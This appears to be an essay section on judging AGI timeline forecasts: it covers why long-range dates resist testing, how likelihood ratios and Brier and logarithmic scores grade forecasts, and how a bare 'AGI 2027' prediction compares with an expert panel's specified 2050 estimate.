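The forecasters with the best measured records answer questions about the near future. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. A date of 2050 is nearly 9,000 days away, about thirty times as far as the 300 days in the study.

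AI systems now have similar records. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026 suggested that they had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions, and in September an AI won a Metaculus forecasting tournament for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the open problem is how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Many AGI dates are conditional, so even the best AI forecaster may be less accurate on them than on an election.

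Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. When well-calibrated forecasters give events a 70% chance, about 70% of those events happen. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions of the same kind, and AGI can arrive only once.

Short-term questions can test some of the assumptions behind a date. Each new METR measurement tests a forecaster's guess about how fast time horizons grow, but none tests in advance the guess about how long a horizon AI needs to replace programmers. Two people might both expect time horizons to double every four months. If one thinks a horizon of one working month is enough, that gives June 2027, and if the other requires ten working years, that gives October 2029. They would make the same short-term forecasts and get the same scores until the summer of 2027.

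*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so both groups had underestimated the pace by a similar amount. Todd found that over the whole period, superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did. Yet their median date for AGI is 2047, three years earlier than the experts' 2050. The AGI dates must therefore depend mostly on beliefs that the short-term questions don't test.

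A date that depends on failed short-term forecasts should still change. Someone whose model assumed slow growth in revenue and benchmark scores should replace those inputs and rerun it. But AGI dates should not all move earlier by the same amount, because some depend mainly on how long companies take to adopt AI, and forecasters have not underestimated the speed of adoption so far.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

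When a year passes without AGI, people who doubted that it would come deserve some credit. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the year and another gave it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second forecaster is

(1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.50) = 1.9

Somebody who had trusted them equally should now give the doubter 1.9 / 2.9, or 66%, of their trust. If AGI had arrived, the ratio would have been 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, in favour of the other forecaster. So one year without AGI is weak evidence against a person who expects it soon, while its arrival would be strong evidence against a person who dismissed it. Repeated misses add up, so if both forecasters give the same odds every year and AGI doesn't arrive for four years, the ratio becomes 1.9⁴, or 13, in favour of the doubter.

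To grade many forecasts fairly, we need a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows why the squaring matters for a forecaster who believes the chance is 30%.

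| Probability stated | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by saying 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Without the squaring, the same forecaster does best by claiming that the event is impossible. The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The difference between two people's logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, here ln(1.9), or 0.64. The penalty for false certainty is unlimited, since anyone who gave 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity.

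Forecasters can use either rule long before AGI arrives by treating whether it has arrived by the end of each year as a separate yes-or-no question. This requires them to publish a whole distribution rather than only a year.

Public scorekeepers usually count hits and misses instead. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the record of an annual review that has graded its own predictions since 2018. Of 69 predictions, 33 were hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. Nobody can tell how good that rate is, because the predictions carried no probabilities. It would be good if everyone else had thought the predictions unlikely, but poor if they were safe bets.

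Grading your own predictions also takes discipline. In 2021 the report predicted that a small model would match the best score on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters. It counted this as a hit even though Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% with about a fifth as many. Its recent grading has been stricter. Last year it predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents and that spending on advertising for agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did buy things, but there was no sign that either figure had been reached, so the report recorded a miss. Lee says that a numerical threshold makes it possible to record a miss honestly.

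### Questions to ask about a date

The latest edition of the same review makes nine predictions for the coming year, the last of which is, in full, "AGI 2027." According to Lee, the only reason given for the date is that AI is progressing very fast. Nathan Benaich, who writes the review, says in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) that he has invested in AI companies since 2013.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a much later date but specified it far better. The table compares the two forecasts on eight questions.

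| Question | "AGI 2027" | The panel's experts: 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| What event? | No definition | AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in mainly non-physical work, as judged by most panelists |
| How likely by then? | Not stated | 50% if AGI arrives before 2100, or about 40% overall |
| Under what conditions? | None stated | Arrival before 2100 |
| From what inputs? | Fast progress | Each expert's judgement, with written reasons |
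| How sensitive is it? | Nothing to vary | Dropping the condition gives about 2057, and other wordings might move it further |
| How independent is it? | One investor's view | Many people, who follow much of the same news |
| What did the forecaster say before? | No AGI date among the 69 graded predictions | The institute surveys the same people repeatedly |
| What is the forecaster's record? | 48% hits, on other kinds of question | Too slow on recent benchmarks |

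Lee rates four of the review's other eight predictions as easy to grade, such as the one about whether a US state will make businesses accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. Grading two others depends on companies disclosing an incident, and the last two are hard to grade because people could disagree about the measurement. Only "AGI 2027" can't be graded. Even its deadline is unclear, because the review appears each October, before the year is over.

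Lee also considers two defences of the claim. The first is that it may be more of a slogan than a forecast. The second is that people disagree about what AGI means, and choosing a definition partly decides the answer, so leaving it out could be more honest. The second defence is weak, because forecasters can say what they are predicting without settling what AGI really is. The panel's members, for example, could use the definition they were given without agreeing that it was the best one.

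The panel's forecast has weaknesses too. Secondary accounts of its definition differ. Lee's version refers to 90% of non-physical work and adds that the AI may cost at most five times as much as a person. The greatest weakness is the inputs, because the written reasons help but don't form a calculation that someone else can repeat or correct.

The review's record can't make up for what "AGI 2027" leaves out either. For predictions made through 2024, its accuracy ranged from 75% on industry to 38% on geopolitics and investment, according to State of AI Report, so even within AI its success on one subject is weak evidence of success on another. Benaich could easily have written a prediction that people could score, such as a 30% chance that by 31 December 2027 most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will agree that AGI exists under their definition. The institute could then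 ask them in January 2028, and anyone could work out his Brier score, which would be 0.49 if most members agreed and 0.09 if they didn't.
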